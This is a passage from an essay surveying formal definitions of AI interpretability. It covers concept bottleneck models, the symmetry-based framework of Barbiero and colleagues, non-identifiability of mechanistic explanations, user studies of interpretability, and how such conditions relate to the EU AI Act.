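Whether the stricter condition reduces accuracy depends on the task. Barbiero and colleagues argue that if many different models fit the data almost equally well, some of them are likely to be interpretable. This is plausible for predicting reoffending, where Rudin's three-rule model was as accurate as a much larger one, and for the knee X-rays, where Koh and colleagues found that a bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. In these cases, a few concepts held nearly all the relevant information. If the concepts leave out information that the task needs, redesigning the predictor cannot recover it, so developers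 have to add concepts or accept a residual.

A longer list of concepts could reduce the loss of accuracy, but it might make the model too large for anyone to follow. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* provides the best evidence on this at a realistic size. It compared models with and without concepts across three orders of magnitude of computing power. Adding the concepts made the models slightly less efficient, and the difference did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B, which uses 4% of its parameters to handle concepts, came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

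Larger models also predicted the labelled concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual. If the trend continues, models with a residual should become more like true bottlenecks as they grow. But these models also use concepts they learned on their own, so the comparison does not show how much accuracy they would lose by relying only on concepts that people had labelled in advance.

### Mechanistic methods by the same standard

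Barbiero and colleagues compare about 50 methods in a table and mark sparse autoencoders, circuits and causal abstraction as failing all three symmetries. Researchers apply these methods after training, so the model can still compute its answers from anything in its internal activity. Barbiero and colleagues add that a new version of a model may contain completely different features, so researchers would have to match features to human concepts again with every release.

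The November version of the table gives the same marks to Cammarata's essay, which argues that most neurons in large networks are understandable. Cammarata revisited InceptionV1, an early image model in which researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. After improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also has a new explanation for the neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the neuron detects a V shape they share.

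The two verdicts rest on different criteria. Cammarata asks whether a researcher can work out what a neuron does, and the researcher may discover the concept along the way. The SIM requires a method to guarantee that the model's answers depend only on concepts the user already has, combined in a way the user can follow. A researcher might describe every neuron in a network correctly and still not have this guarantee.

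However, a model can meet a condition that nobody imposed on it. In image models like this one, a linear step usually turns the last layer's activity into the answer. If users can learn what nearly every neuron in that layer means, and the neurons rank images as users do, then the answer is a weighted sum of shared concepts. The network would then come close to meeting the SIM's conditions without a bottleneck or a penalty. Researchers could test this by computing the violation scores for the model itself. The table does not include these scores because its grades are based on what each method enforces.

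Language models are further from meeting the conditions, because information can bypass the neurons in any one layer and neurons in later layers recombine it in complicated ways. In their companion study to the essay, Tigges and colleagues use three criteria: few neurons matter at a time, a short description captures what each one does, and that description predicts when the neuron will be active. When they kept only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the parts of one language model that were in use, its prediction loss rose by 2.9%.

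*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold, and a user who has to follow the computation is limited by that number, not the share.

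Other researchers doubt that legible neurons are enough for understanding the network. In the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that more than 99.99% of the workings of the most advanced models are still not understood. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neurons have one main function can both be roughly right, because researchers can know what most neurons respond to and still know very little about how they work together.

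## Whether a formal condition picks out one explanation

Passing a formal test means little if every model can pass it, or if a model passes under many conflicting explanations. Barbiero and colleagues (2025) concede that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and user. They compare the search for these to science, where someone observes an unknown function and hypothesizes what its variables mean and how they combine. But several hypotheses can fit the same observations.

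### Swapped labels

Barbiero and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that has two concepts with Latin labels, "nulla" (zero) and "unum" (one). Given a picture of a 0, the model wrongly turns "nulla" off and "unum" on, but still correctly outputs "par" (even). Suppose we translate "nulla" as "one" and "unum" as "zero". The user then reads that the digit is a zero and not a one, works out that it is even, and agrees with the model. The diagram commutes, although each Latin label means the opposite of what the model uses it for.

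Whether this does harm depends on which words the user sees. The translation cancels the labelling mistake, so a user who sees the English words isn't misled, but one who sees the Latin labels will think the picture shows a 1, expect "odd", and discover that something is wrong.

The mistake would be much harder to discover if the model gave the same answer for zeros and ones. For example, the model might only decide whether a picture contains a digit. Someone reading the Latin labels would then predict every answer correctly while misidentifying every digit.

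### Reasoning shortcuts

Swapped labels are one kind of reasoning shortcut, in which a model reaches the right answers through concepts with the wrong meanings. The term comes from research on neuro-symbolic models, in which a neural network computes concepts, and logical rules then turn them into an answer. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and Teso, 2023) describes shortcuts as unintended optima of training. The wrong concepts reach the same minimum training error as the right ones, so longer training does not correct them.

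Suppose a model calls an object an apple if it is red and round. In the training photographs, the red objects are exactly the round ones. The model's encoder has to output values for "red" and "round", but the developers label only the final answer.

For red, round objects, the encoder must output "yes" for both concepts, because nothing else gives "apple". For objects that are neither, any of the other three pairs of values gives the right answer. The photographs contain no objects that are only red or only round, so the encoder can output any of the four pairs for each of those. If the encoder's output depends only on colour and shape, 1 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 encoders have perfect accuracy, and only one has both concepts right. More labels reduce the number:

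| What the developers label | Encoders that fit |
|---|---|
| Final answers | 48 |
| Final answers and concepts, in the same photographs | 16 |
| The same, plus the concepts for a red banana | 4 |
| The same, plus the concepts for a green ball | 1 |

One of the 16 encoders in the second row uses shape for both concepts. It matches every concept label in the training photographs but would classify a red banana as not red. The developers need labels for objects that fit only one of the two concepts, and more photographs of the usual kind would not help.

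Varied photographs are not enough to pick out one encoder either if the developers label only the answers. Even with all four kinds of object in the training data, 27 encoders would fit the labels, because three of the four kinds share the answer "not an apple".

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) give a more dangerous example in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. A self-driving car follows the rule that it must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Its concept "red light" could also respond to pedestrians, and the car would still stop whenever it should. Suppose engineers then add an exception that lets the car proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. In an emergency, the car would mistake a pedestrian for a red light and drive on. Measuring accuracy on the original task could not have revealed the fault, and neither could checking every row of the rule's table,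 because the rule was correct.

Developers usually train a concept bottleneck model's task predictor as well as its concept encoder, which adds another ambiguity. If red and round always occur together, the predictor could learn "red", "round" or "red and round" as its rule, even if the encoder identifies both concepts perfectly.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Causal abstraction seems harder to satisfy by accident, because the network and the algorithm must also agree when experimenters swap intermediate values. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this gives no protection if the alignment map, which translates the network's activity into the algorithm's variables, can be any reversible function. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves it, under a few further assumptions:

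- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences and digital images can.
- Every layer of the network keeps enough information to tell all the inputs apart.
- Every layer can produce any output, given the right activity.
- The algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.

The result is less surprising given that a complicated enough map can carry out the algorithm itself if every input produces distinct activity in the network. The map can identify the input from that activity, compute the answer the algorithm would give after the swap, and insert activity that produces it.

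Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must name the recipient, Juana. The proposed algorithm first checks the order in which the names appear, then chooses between them. The researchers used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task.

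When the map was a neural network, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size with 100% interchange intervention accuracy. It also matched, less closely, the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which cannot do the task. In a separate test on a small network with random parameters, an algorithm for comparing two pairs of inputs scored over 80%.

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues tested a learned map on sentences with new names, its accuracy was low. Another algorithm, which copies the first input, scored about 50% with every type of map, probably because the maps were too small. A high score is therefore some evidence that the network uses the algorithm if the map works on unfamiliar inputs, but very weak evidence if the map is flexible and the inputs are familiar.

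### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations passed strict tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit.

"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" reports 85 circuits in a network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, a circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 ways, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total. The paper also starts with two algorithms for XOR and looks for places in the network that match their steps. It reports 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

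These explanations can contradict each other about what the network does. For example, one explanation of a network that computes XOR might be that it checks that at least one switch is up and that they are not both up. Another might be that it checks whether only the first is up, then whether only the second is. Both explanations give the right answer for every input, but only the first implies that the network checks for both switches being up.

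Méloux and colleagues did not count interpretations that only swapped 0 and 1, so relabelling does not inflate the counts. But adding a connection that makes no difference creates a new circuit, so the number of circuits probably overstates how much the explanations disagree.

The task is also tiny, with only four input combinations apart from added noise. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, which suggests that spare capacity causes some of the ambiguity. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks had exactly one. In a larger network trained on handwritten 0s and 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can list all the circuits in a large language model, so it is unclear how bad the problem is there.

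In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues distinguish two reasons why several explanations may fit. In underspecification, there is too little evidence to choose between them. In overdetermination, the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. Researchers have found, for instance, that removing one part of a network can leave its behaviour unchanged because other parts compensate.

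Researchers can reduce underspecification by allowing fewer kinds of explanation, but overdetermination requires more targeted interventions, such as switching off two parts together. If a network has two redundant circuits, an explanation that includes both may be more accurate than one that includes only the circuit a test selects.

### Explanations of untrained networks

A test is also open to doubt if a network that has learned nothing can do well on it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked a common way of scoring sparse autoencoders for this problem. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random parameters. To score 100 features from each autoencoder, they had a separate language model describe each feature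 and then use the description to judge which words in new text would activate that feature.

In many settings, the descriptions were about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained ones, though the gap was wider for the smallest models. As a control, the experimenters replaced every word with fresh random noise before it entered a trained model, and the scores fell almost to chance. The score therefore measures something, but a high score doesn't show that the network has learned anything.

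A random network can score well because it still responds consistently to each word. One feature from an untrained network responded to "trainers" whether the text was about people, training equipment or shoes. Such a feature is easy to explain, and the explanation may correctly describe the simple processing that even a random network does.

Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activated each feature. The trained networks did look different by this measure, especially in later layers, where features responded to a wider range of words. They therefore claim only that a high average score doesn't show that sparse autoencoders have found learned computation, not that the autoencoders find nothing in trained networks.

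### One attribution for opposite behaviours

Feature attribution has the reverse problem. Models that behave in opposite ways can receive the same explanation. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that satisfy two formal conditions. Completeness requires the features' shares of the credit to add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline data. Linearity requires that, if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most popular methods, satisfy both.

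Suppose a loan model uses only income, and gives one applicant a 0.6 chance of approval and the average applicant a 0.4 chance. Completeness requires income's share to be the difference, 0.2. The applicant can't infer from this share that earning a little more would help. Income would have the same share in any two models with the same output for this applicant and the same average, even if the chance of approval rises with income at that point in one model and falls in the other.

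Bilodeau and colleagues proved that if a class of models is flexible enough, as most neural networks are, someone who sees only a complete and linear attribution cannot be guaranteed to do better than random guessing about how the model responds to changes in a feature. This is a worst-case result and does not apply to linear models. But even in a simple family of polynomials with one input, the attribution pointed in the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time on average.

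They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and tested how well attributions showed which way to change a feature or whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Simpler methods, such as taking the gradient, sometimes did better on tabular data, but not on images.

The gradient is reliable for extremely small changes. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and rerunning the model as many times as necessary. This takes more computing time, and the user must first decide exactly which question to ask. But it answers that question directly, whereas completeness and linearity do not guarantee an answer to any question the applicant is likely to have.

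### Restricting the translation

The most obvious reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones, and their results give this some support. With a neural network as the map, the 410-million-parameter model matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, even before it had learned anything. With a linear map, the match improved as the model got better at the task.

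However, Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn this observation into a formal justification. A linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the map may also have learned part of the task. There is also strong evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly, so researchers who allow only linear maps could wrongly conclude that those concepts are absent.

Recent work adds further restrictions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps and limits how much the maps can amplify a network's activity. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable. It therefore uses a stricter form of causal abstraction, in which each variable has its own block of the network.

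That stricter form requires separate blocks by definition. Linearity is an assumption about how networks store information and does not follow from any definition of causal abstraction, so researchers need evidence for it in each case.

The symmetry definition handles this objection better. A sound translation, as Barbiero and colleagues define it, only exchanges words for the same objects, so the definition itself prevents the translation from carrying out an algorithm. But this only moves the problem to the encoder, which can still do all the computation, as in the model whose only concept is "apple".

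### Labelling the concepts

Barbiero and colleagues accept that swapped labels cannot be corrected without additional information. Developers can supply it during training by specifying what each concept must mean, or afterwards by using a probe to match the model's variables to human concepts. In the Latin example, a probe would show that the variable labelled "unum" responds to zeros, and the developers could then swap the two labels.

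The 2026 definition by Barbiero and colleagues requires concept closure, so it justifies asking for concepts with the right meanings. But it doesn't specify which photographs people should label, or how many.

Sometimes very few labels are enough. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) shows how a single labelled image of each digit can reveal which assignment of concepts is correct, because images of the same digit look alike. Settling the meaning of "ripe" or "harmful" would probably take many more examples. Labels may also fail to separate concepts that always vary together. Joshi and colleagues give the example of text in which sentiment and topic always change together, so a method can recover only a mixture of the two.

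Developers could instead check whether the rules themselves leave only one possible assignment. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) starts with a simple test for assignments that give each concept value a different meaning. If exchanging two values turns one valid assignment into another, the rules allow a shortcut. In the driving example, exchanging "pedestrian" and "red light" leaves the rule unchanged, so the rule fails the test. Some rules pass the test but still allow shortcuts that involve more complicated rearrangements.

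Takemura and colleagues developed an algorithm that determines whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts, and another that adds constraints until only the intended assignment remains. They tested the approach on eight benchmark domains. It can require a lot of computing time, because checking for shortcuts is coNP-complete and finding the smallest set of constraints to add is NP-hard. Suitable constraints may also be hard to find. For example, ordinary traffic law doesn't distinguish a pedestrian from a red light if both only ever mean "stop".

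Marconato and colleagues conclude that preventing shortcuts without extensive annotation is still an open problem. Models with tens of thousands of concepts would probably need the most annotation, because people would have to find cases that separate each concept from those it usually appears with.

### Comparing with random networks

Random baselines are easier to run. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues propose running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random parameters and accepting a finding only if the trained network does clearly better. For probes, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects look much smaller. Researchers can also randomise only part of the network, or use a partly trained version, depending on what they want to rule out.

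The main drawback of this comparison is that researchers have to repeat the analysis, which can take substantial work if it involves training another sparse autoencoder. None of the formal definitions requires the comparison. It comes from ordinary statistical practice, so researchers can use it with whichever definition they prefer.

Méloux and colleagues call comparing a trained network with a random one "a low bar". The comparison can show that an explanation depends on something the network learned, but not that the explanation is the right one. It would not help to choose between the 85 circuits for XOR, because they all come from the same trained network.

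### Accepting more than one answer

The remaining option, which Joshi and colleagues recommend, is to report the whole equivalence class of explanations rather than a single one. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists already do something similar by accepting both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

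A model's probabilities can also reflect this uncertainty. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) proposes that a model should spread its probability evenly over the concept assignments that its training cannot distinguish. In the driving example, a photograph might show either a pedestrian or a red light, and the model would give each a probability of 0.5.

But the model has to treat the two concepts as alternatives. If it treated them as independent, the probability that neither was present would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the rule would give "stop" a probability of only 0.75. Training penalises that lower probability, so a model that treats its concepts as independent tends to assign a high probability to one of them without evidence for it.

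Admitting the uncertainty is safer, but it doesn't help the car determine whether there is a pedestrian. Learning that two explanations of a diagnosis fit equally well also doesn't help a doctor if they lead to different treatments.

How much we lose by accepting this reply therefore depends on whether the differences between the explanations matter. All 48 encoders for the apple model are equally good if every future object is either red and round or neither. They stop being equivalent when someone photographs a red banana, or when a user sets "red" to 0 and expects the model to ignore colour. The symmetry definition requires only that some sound translation exists, so it doesn't determine which of these differences are harmless. Someone has to decide that separately, by specifying which objects the model will be used on and what its users will do with the concepts.

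## Whether formal conditions predict what people understand

Barbiero and colleagues treat interpretability as something researchers can measure without a user study once they have fixed the premises about the user. Similarly, a laboratory can measure the sugar in an apple without asking anyone to taste it, but it needs tasters to find out whether sugar content predicts how sweet people find the apple.

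Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, hold that what counts as interpretable "should be defined by user behavior". They argue that researchers cannot measure interpretability directly, and can only change a model's size or how much of it people see, then measure whether people predict its output or notice its mistakes. By their definition, a formal condition that does not track this performance does not measure interpretability.

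The practical disagreement is about whether developers can rely on the scores instead of testing people. To settle it, researchers would have to test whether people predict a model's outputs on unseen inputs better when its violation score is low. If so, developers could use the scores as a cheap substitute for many user studies. If not, the scores would still be well defined, but developers could learn nothing about users from a low score. Researchers would also have to measure beforehand what the participants can reason about. Otherwise, a defender of the scores could explain away any failure by saying the participants were the wrong kind of user.

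### Counting steps and concepts

Several experiments have compared simpler formal properties with people's performance. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) counted the operations a model performs on one input. For example, reaching one endpoint of a decision tree took 17 operations, and reaching a deeper one took 32. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried their best.

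Each person worked out the yes-or-no output of a decision tree, a linear model and a small neural network, using worksheets for the arithmetic. They then said what each model would output after a small change to the input. No model had more than five inputs.

| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
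| Linear model | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give the right answer half the time on each question. The ranking matches the common belief about these models, but more than a third of participants got the linear model wrong even with a worksheet. This matters for the symmetry definition, which often uses linear functions as its example of what users can reason about. However, the worksheet ended with an awkward exponential formula, and Slack and colleagues suspect some people did not understand the task.

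People took longer as the number of operations rose. Their accuracy clearly fell only for decision trees, although the abstract describes a general decline. The linear models and networks covered narrower ranges of operations, and these ranges did not overlap, so the study cannot separate the effect of the number of operations from the effect of model type.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, also found a clearer effect on time than on accuracy. They wrote sets of rules about which foods or medicines suit imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people and kept 367, excluding most of the others for failing the practice questions. Correct answers took about 1 second longer for each extra line of rules and about 6 seconds longer for each new concept. Repeating a condition in more lines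 did not significantly affect the time. None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, probably because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed.

These results are a problem for the SIM, because none of its scores measures the number of concepts. They also give some reason to doubt the recipe of building a model from small steps, each with a named concept. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a combination of conditions in place than when the rules defined it separately and gave it a name. But these concepts were new to the participants, while the recipe uses concepts that the user already knows, which may take less time to process.

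### Predicting a model without catching its errors

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a linear model. The model used either eight features or two (floor area and the number of bathrooms). Some participants saw its coefficients (the amount each feature adds to the price), and others saw only its predictions. For almost every apartment, the two-feature and eight-feature versions predicted the same price.

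People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. Those who saw the coefficients of the eight-feature model were worst, behind even people who saw no coefficients. Yet the SIM's function-class score would be zero for both models, because both are linear. Hiding the coefficients does not change the function, so no score computed from the function alone could have predicted the effect of hiding them.

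Barbiero and colleagues could reply that they leave the display, among other things, to user studies. That reply does not explain the difference between two visible coefficients and eight. They could describe a user who can handle only a few features, but someone would then have to measure how many.

Being able to predict the model did not make people use it better. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions. Participants who saw the two coefficients followed the model no more closely than those who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model.

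The more surprising result concerned an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its predicted price was far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the model's coefficients corrected this error less than people who could not. The same happened in the second experiment, which used lower prices, and in the fourth.

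Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra information distracted people from the odd layout. Participants in the first two experiments had also just predicted the model's output, which may have anchored them to its price. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It also disappeared in the fourth experiment when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. The harm therefore seems avoidable, but a developer who checked only whether people could predict the model's output would have missed it.

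The coefficients did help the researchers, who saw from them that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and designed the unusual apartments around that error. The researchers were looking for faults and had time to think, while the participants were trying to price an apartment. A formal description of the user may therefore have to include the user's task.

### Faithfulness and usefulness

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether a formal measure of faithfulness predicts how useful a heat map is. To compute the measure, researchers remove the pixels that the map marks as most important and record how far the model's score for its answer falls. Colin and colleagues tested 1,150 people online and kept about 240 for each of three tasks. Participants studied 15 images with the model's answers, in three batches of five. Some also saw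 heat maps from one of six attribution methods. After each batch, participants predicted the model's answers to seven new images, shown without heat maps.

In one task, the model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. By the last test, people who had studied heat maps from the best method predicted 84% of the model's answers, compared with 63% for people who had seen no maps. The gains were smaller when the model classified leaves. None of the methods helped people predict how a model would classify two kinds of fox that it often confused.

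The faithfulness scores did not predict which methods would help, and if anything, the more faithful methods were slightly less useful. Simpler heat maps were only weakly associated with better predictions. The visual difference between the highlighted regions in the two classes was a stronger predictor. A map can show that the model relied on a fox's ears, for example, but not which feature of the ears mattered. These correlations are rough because they rest on only six methods in each of three tasks.

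This shows that a plausible formal measure can fail to predict what people understand, even when researchers have used it for years to choose between methods. It is not direct evidence against Barbiero and colleagues' conditions, because they already reject heat maps.

A more recent paper, *ConEx* (2026), reports that its concept-based heat maps beat earlier ones on both faithfulness and human understandability. This is compatible with the earlier result, since one method can do well on both measures even if the two are unrelated across methods.

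People's own ratings can also mislead. *Evaluating Explainable AI* compared five explanation methods on two types of data and two types of question, which gave 20 results. The 32 participants, all undergraduates, predicted a model's outputs before and after they saw explanations. Only two results showed a significant improvement, and about one in 20 would do so by chance. A method called LIME, which approximates the model near one input with a simple linear formula, raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on tables of personal data. The prototype method raised it by 10 points when participants had to predict the effect of altering an input.

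The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped, so we should be cautious about studies that collect only ratings. In *FaCT* (2025), for example, 38 volunteers rated one model's concepts as far more interpretable than another's features, but this does not show that they could have predicted what either model would do.

### People using concept bottleneck models

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing a symmetry condition, because it studied people using concept bottleneck models. Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images, and 104 lay people played blackjack. Both groups received advice from a model. Some blackjack players saw only the advice, while others also saw concept values, such as the total of their cards. Some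 of the players who saw these values could also change them.

With the more accurate of two blackjack models, players who saw the concepts chose the right move 91% of the time, compared with 85% for those who saw only the advice. With the less accurate model, the figures were 81% and 78%. The overall improvement was barely significant (p = 0.042, one-sided test), and the abstract reports no significant gain in accuracy. Players who changed concept values agreed with the model more often but were not significantly more accurate.

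When people intervened by changing concept values, the values usually became more accurate, but the model's final answers improved only for the less accurate blackjack model. Koh and colleagues had found that accuracy rose when they replaced wrong values automatically. Furby and colleagues suggest that their models weighted the concepts differently than people would have.

This fits the SIM's claim that it is not enough for an output to depend only on shared concepts, and that people must also be able to reason about the rule. In both studies the rule was a small neural network, which the developers had not restricted to a form people could follow. But there was no comparison with a simpler rule, so the study does not show that one would have worked better. Furby and colleagues also measured how often people agreed with the model, which is different from how well they could predict it. A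 player may agree with good advice without knowing how the model produced it.

### Language models in place of people

User studies are slow, so some researchers use a language model in place of the user. It reads an explanation of another model and predicts that model's outputs on new inputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulators can bypass the explanation. For example, a language model that recognises a hostile film review can guess that a classifier will label it "negative", whatever the explanation says. A language model can also keep track of far more rules than a person can, so its correct predictions would not show that a person could make them.

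Researchers have also tested whether language models' explanations of their own answers help predict the models' behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that such explanations significantly improved predictions for every model tested, but the benefit varied a lot between datasets. On the Moral Machines dataset, explanations from several models made the predictions worse. For a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the gain on the paper's normalised scale was −30.4%.

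The overall result may be compatible with the SIM's test of Qwen2.5, in which most of the answer's sensitivity lay outside the written reasoning. An explanation could leave out most of what drives an answer and still help someone predict it, because the explanation and the answer may have common causes. A model with a high violation score could then still be fairly predictable. This is only a possibility, since the two results come from different experiments.

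### An experiment on the symmetry conditions

No published study appears to have tested the symmetry conditions on people. The experiments above suggest how researchers could do it.

The experimenters would first measure the participants. Each person could rank photographs of apples by redness and by size, and the model's concepts would have to match that order. The experimenters would then teach several kinds of rule, such as weighted sums and the exclusive-or rule of the staircase light, and test each person on new cases. Anyone who answered at least 90% correctly would count as able to reason about that kind of rule. To meet Hullman's conditions for an informative study, the experimenters would have to fix this threshold and the scoring of the main test in advance.

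Next, they would build models with the same accuracy, number of concepts and display, but different violation scores. One model would score zero on all three conditions. The others would rank some apples incorrectly by redness, let the leaves in the background affect the output, or combine the concepts using a rule the participant cannot follow. They would include violations of several sizes to test whether people's errors increase with the score.

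The experimenters would randomly assign people to models and let them study some examples. Participants would then predict their model's output for new photographs, with no explanation on the screen. A prediction should count as successful if it matches the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong, as in the user study of a bird classifier in *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026). The model should give wrong answers for half of the photographs so that people cannot succeed just by recognising the fruit. Participants should also predict the effect of changing a concept's value. A separate task should test whether they can catch the model's errors, because the apartment experiments show that this is a different skill.

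The staircase rule would be a good test of whether a formal definition of interpretability should depend on the user. According to the symmetry definition, people who can reason only about weighted sums should do worse on this rule than people who can also reason about exclusive-or, but the two groups should do equally well on a weighted sum. An operation count is the same for everyone, so it cannot predict this pattern.

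Another useful test would use the model that cubes the user's redness score and still gets a perfect zero on all three violation scores. If people who assume linear relationships and cannot see the model's redness values mispredict its output for many apples, the SIM would need a separate score for inference equivariance.

The experiment would need more people per model than the 30 or so that Colin and colleagues had for each method and task, but not an unusual number. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, groups of 30 give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 11 points. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 140 people per model. Colin and colleagues spent about $50 to test one method on one task. At the same rate per person, testing ten models with 140 people each would cost roughly $2,300, or several times that for a longer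 session.

The experimenters could also give the same questions to language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested both people and language models as predictors. Comparing the models' answers with people's here would show whether both make the same mistakes, and so whether language models could replace people in later tests of the scores.

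## Whether formal conditions can show compliance with laws and safety standards

In the abstract of the June 2026 version of *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero and colleagues claim that their framework makes it possible "to verify compliance with safety standards and regulations". If they are right, a regulator could check mathematical conditions to establish that a model complies, without running a user study.

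Barbiero and colleagues give no example of deriving a formal condition from a law or standard and testing a model against it. They say in the introduction that people increasingly use interpretable models to comply with legal standards, and cite two studies of models for hospital patients. Later they describe monotonicity as critical in medical risk scoring, but they do not name a rule that requires it.

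Other papers by Barbiero and colleagues add little on compliance. One from August 2025 repeats the remark about legal standards. *The Standard Interpretable Model* says that anyone can audit a model against the SIM's constraints to determine whether it is interpretable for a given user. Such an audit would help show compliance only if the law requires the property it measures.

### What the rules require

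A rule can require a measurable property, a purpose or a process. For example, rules for cars might require the brakes to stop a car within a certain distance, the warning lights to be easy to understand, and the manufacturer to keep records of its tests. An engineer can check the brakes by measuring the stopping distance, but someone has to read the records and test whether drivers understand the warning lights.

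Most rules about explaining AI systems state a purpose:

| Rule | What it requires | Kind of requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Organisations using a high-risk system can interpret its output and use it appropriately | Purpose |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People overseeing the system can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it | Purpose |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People seriously affected by a decision can get a clear and meaningful explanation | Purpose |
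| EU Court of Justice, case C-203/22 | People can get an intelligible account of how an automated decision used their data | Purpose |
| US Regulation B | Lenders give the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit | Partly a measurable property |
| European aviation guidance | Developers identify who needs explanations and document how they will provide them | Mostly a process |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Nothing binding; it offers guidance on choosing explanation methods | Process |

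The AI Act classes most systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires such systems to be "sufficiently transparent", but the Act has no scale for transparency. Article 14 does not specify how often an overseer must interpret the output correctly. Developers must report the system's accuracy and how they measured it, but how often the system's predictions are right does not show whether anyone understands them.

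Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, could supply the missing numbers. Under Article 40, authorities presume that a system meets the Act's requirements if it conforms to a harmonised standard that covers them. If a standard set a limit on a violation score, passing that formal test would have legal weight, although an authority could still challenge the presumption.

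The EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley. The trade association Leaseurope lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. A bank's credit model would normally be a stand-alone system, so Articles 13 and 14 should apply to it from December 2027 instead of August 2026. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so the postponement may not cover it.

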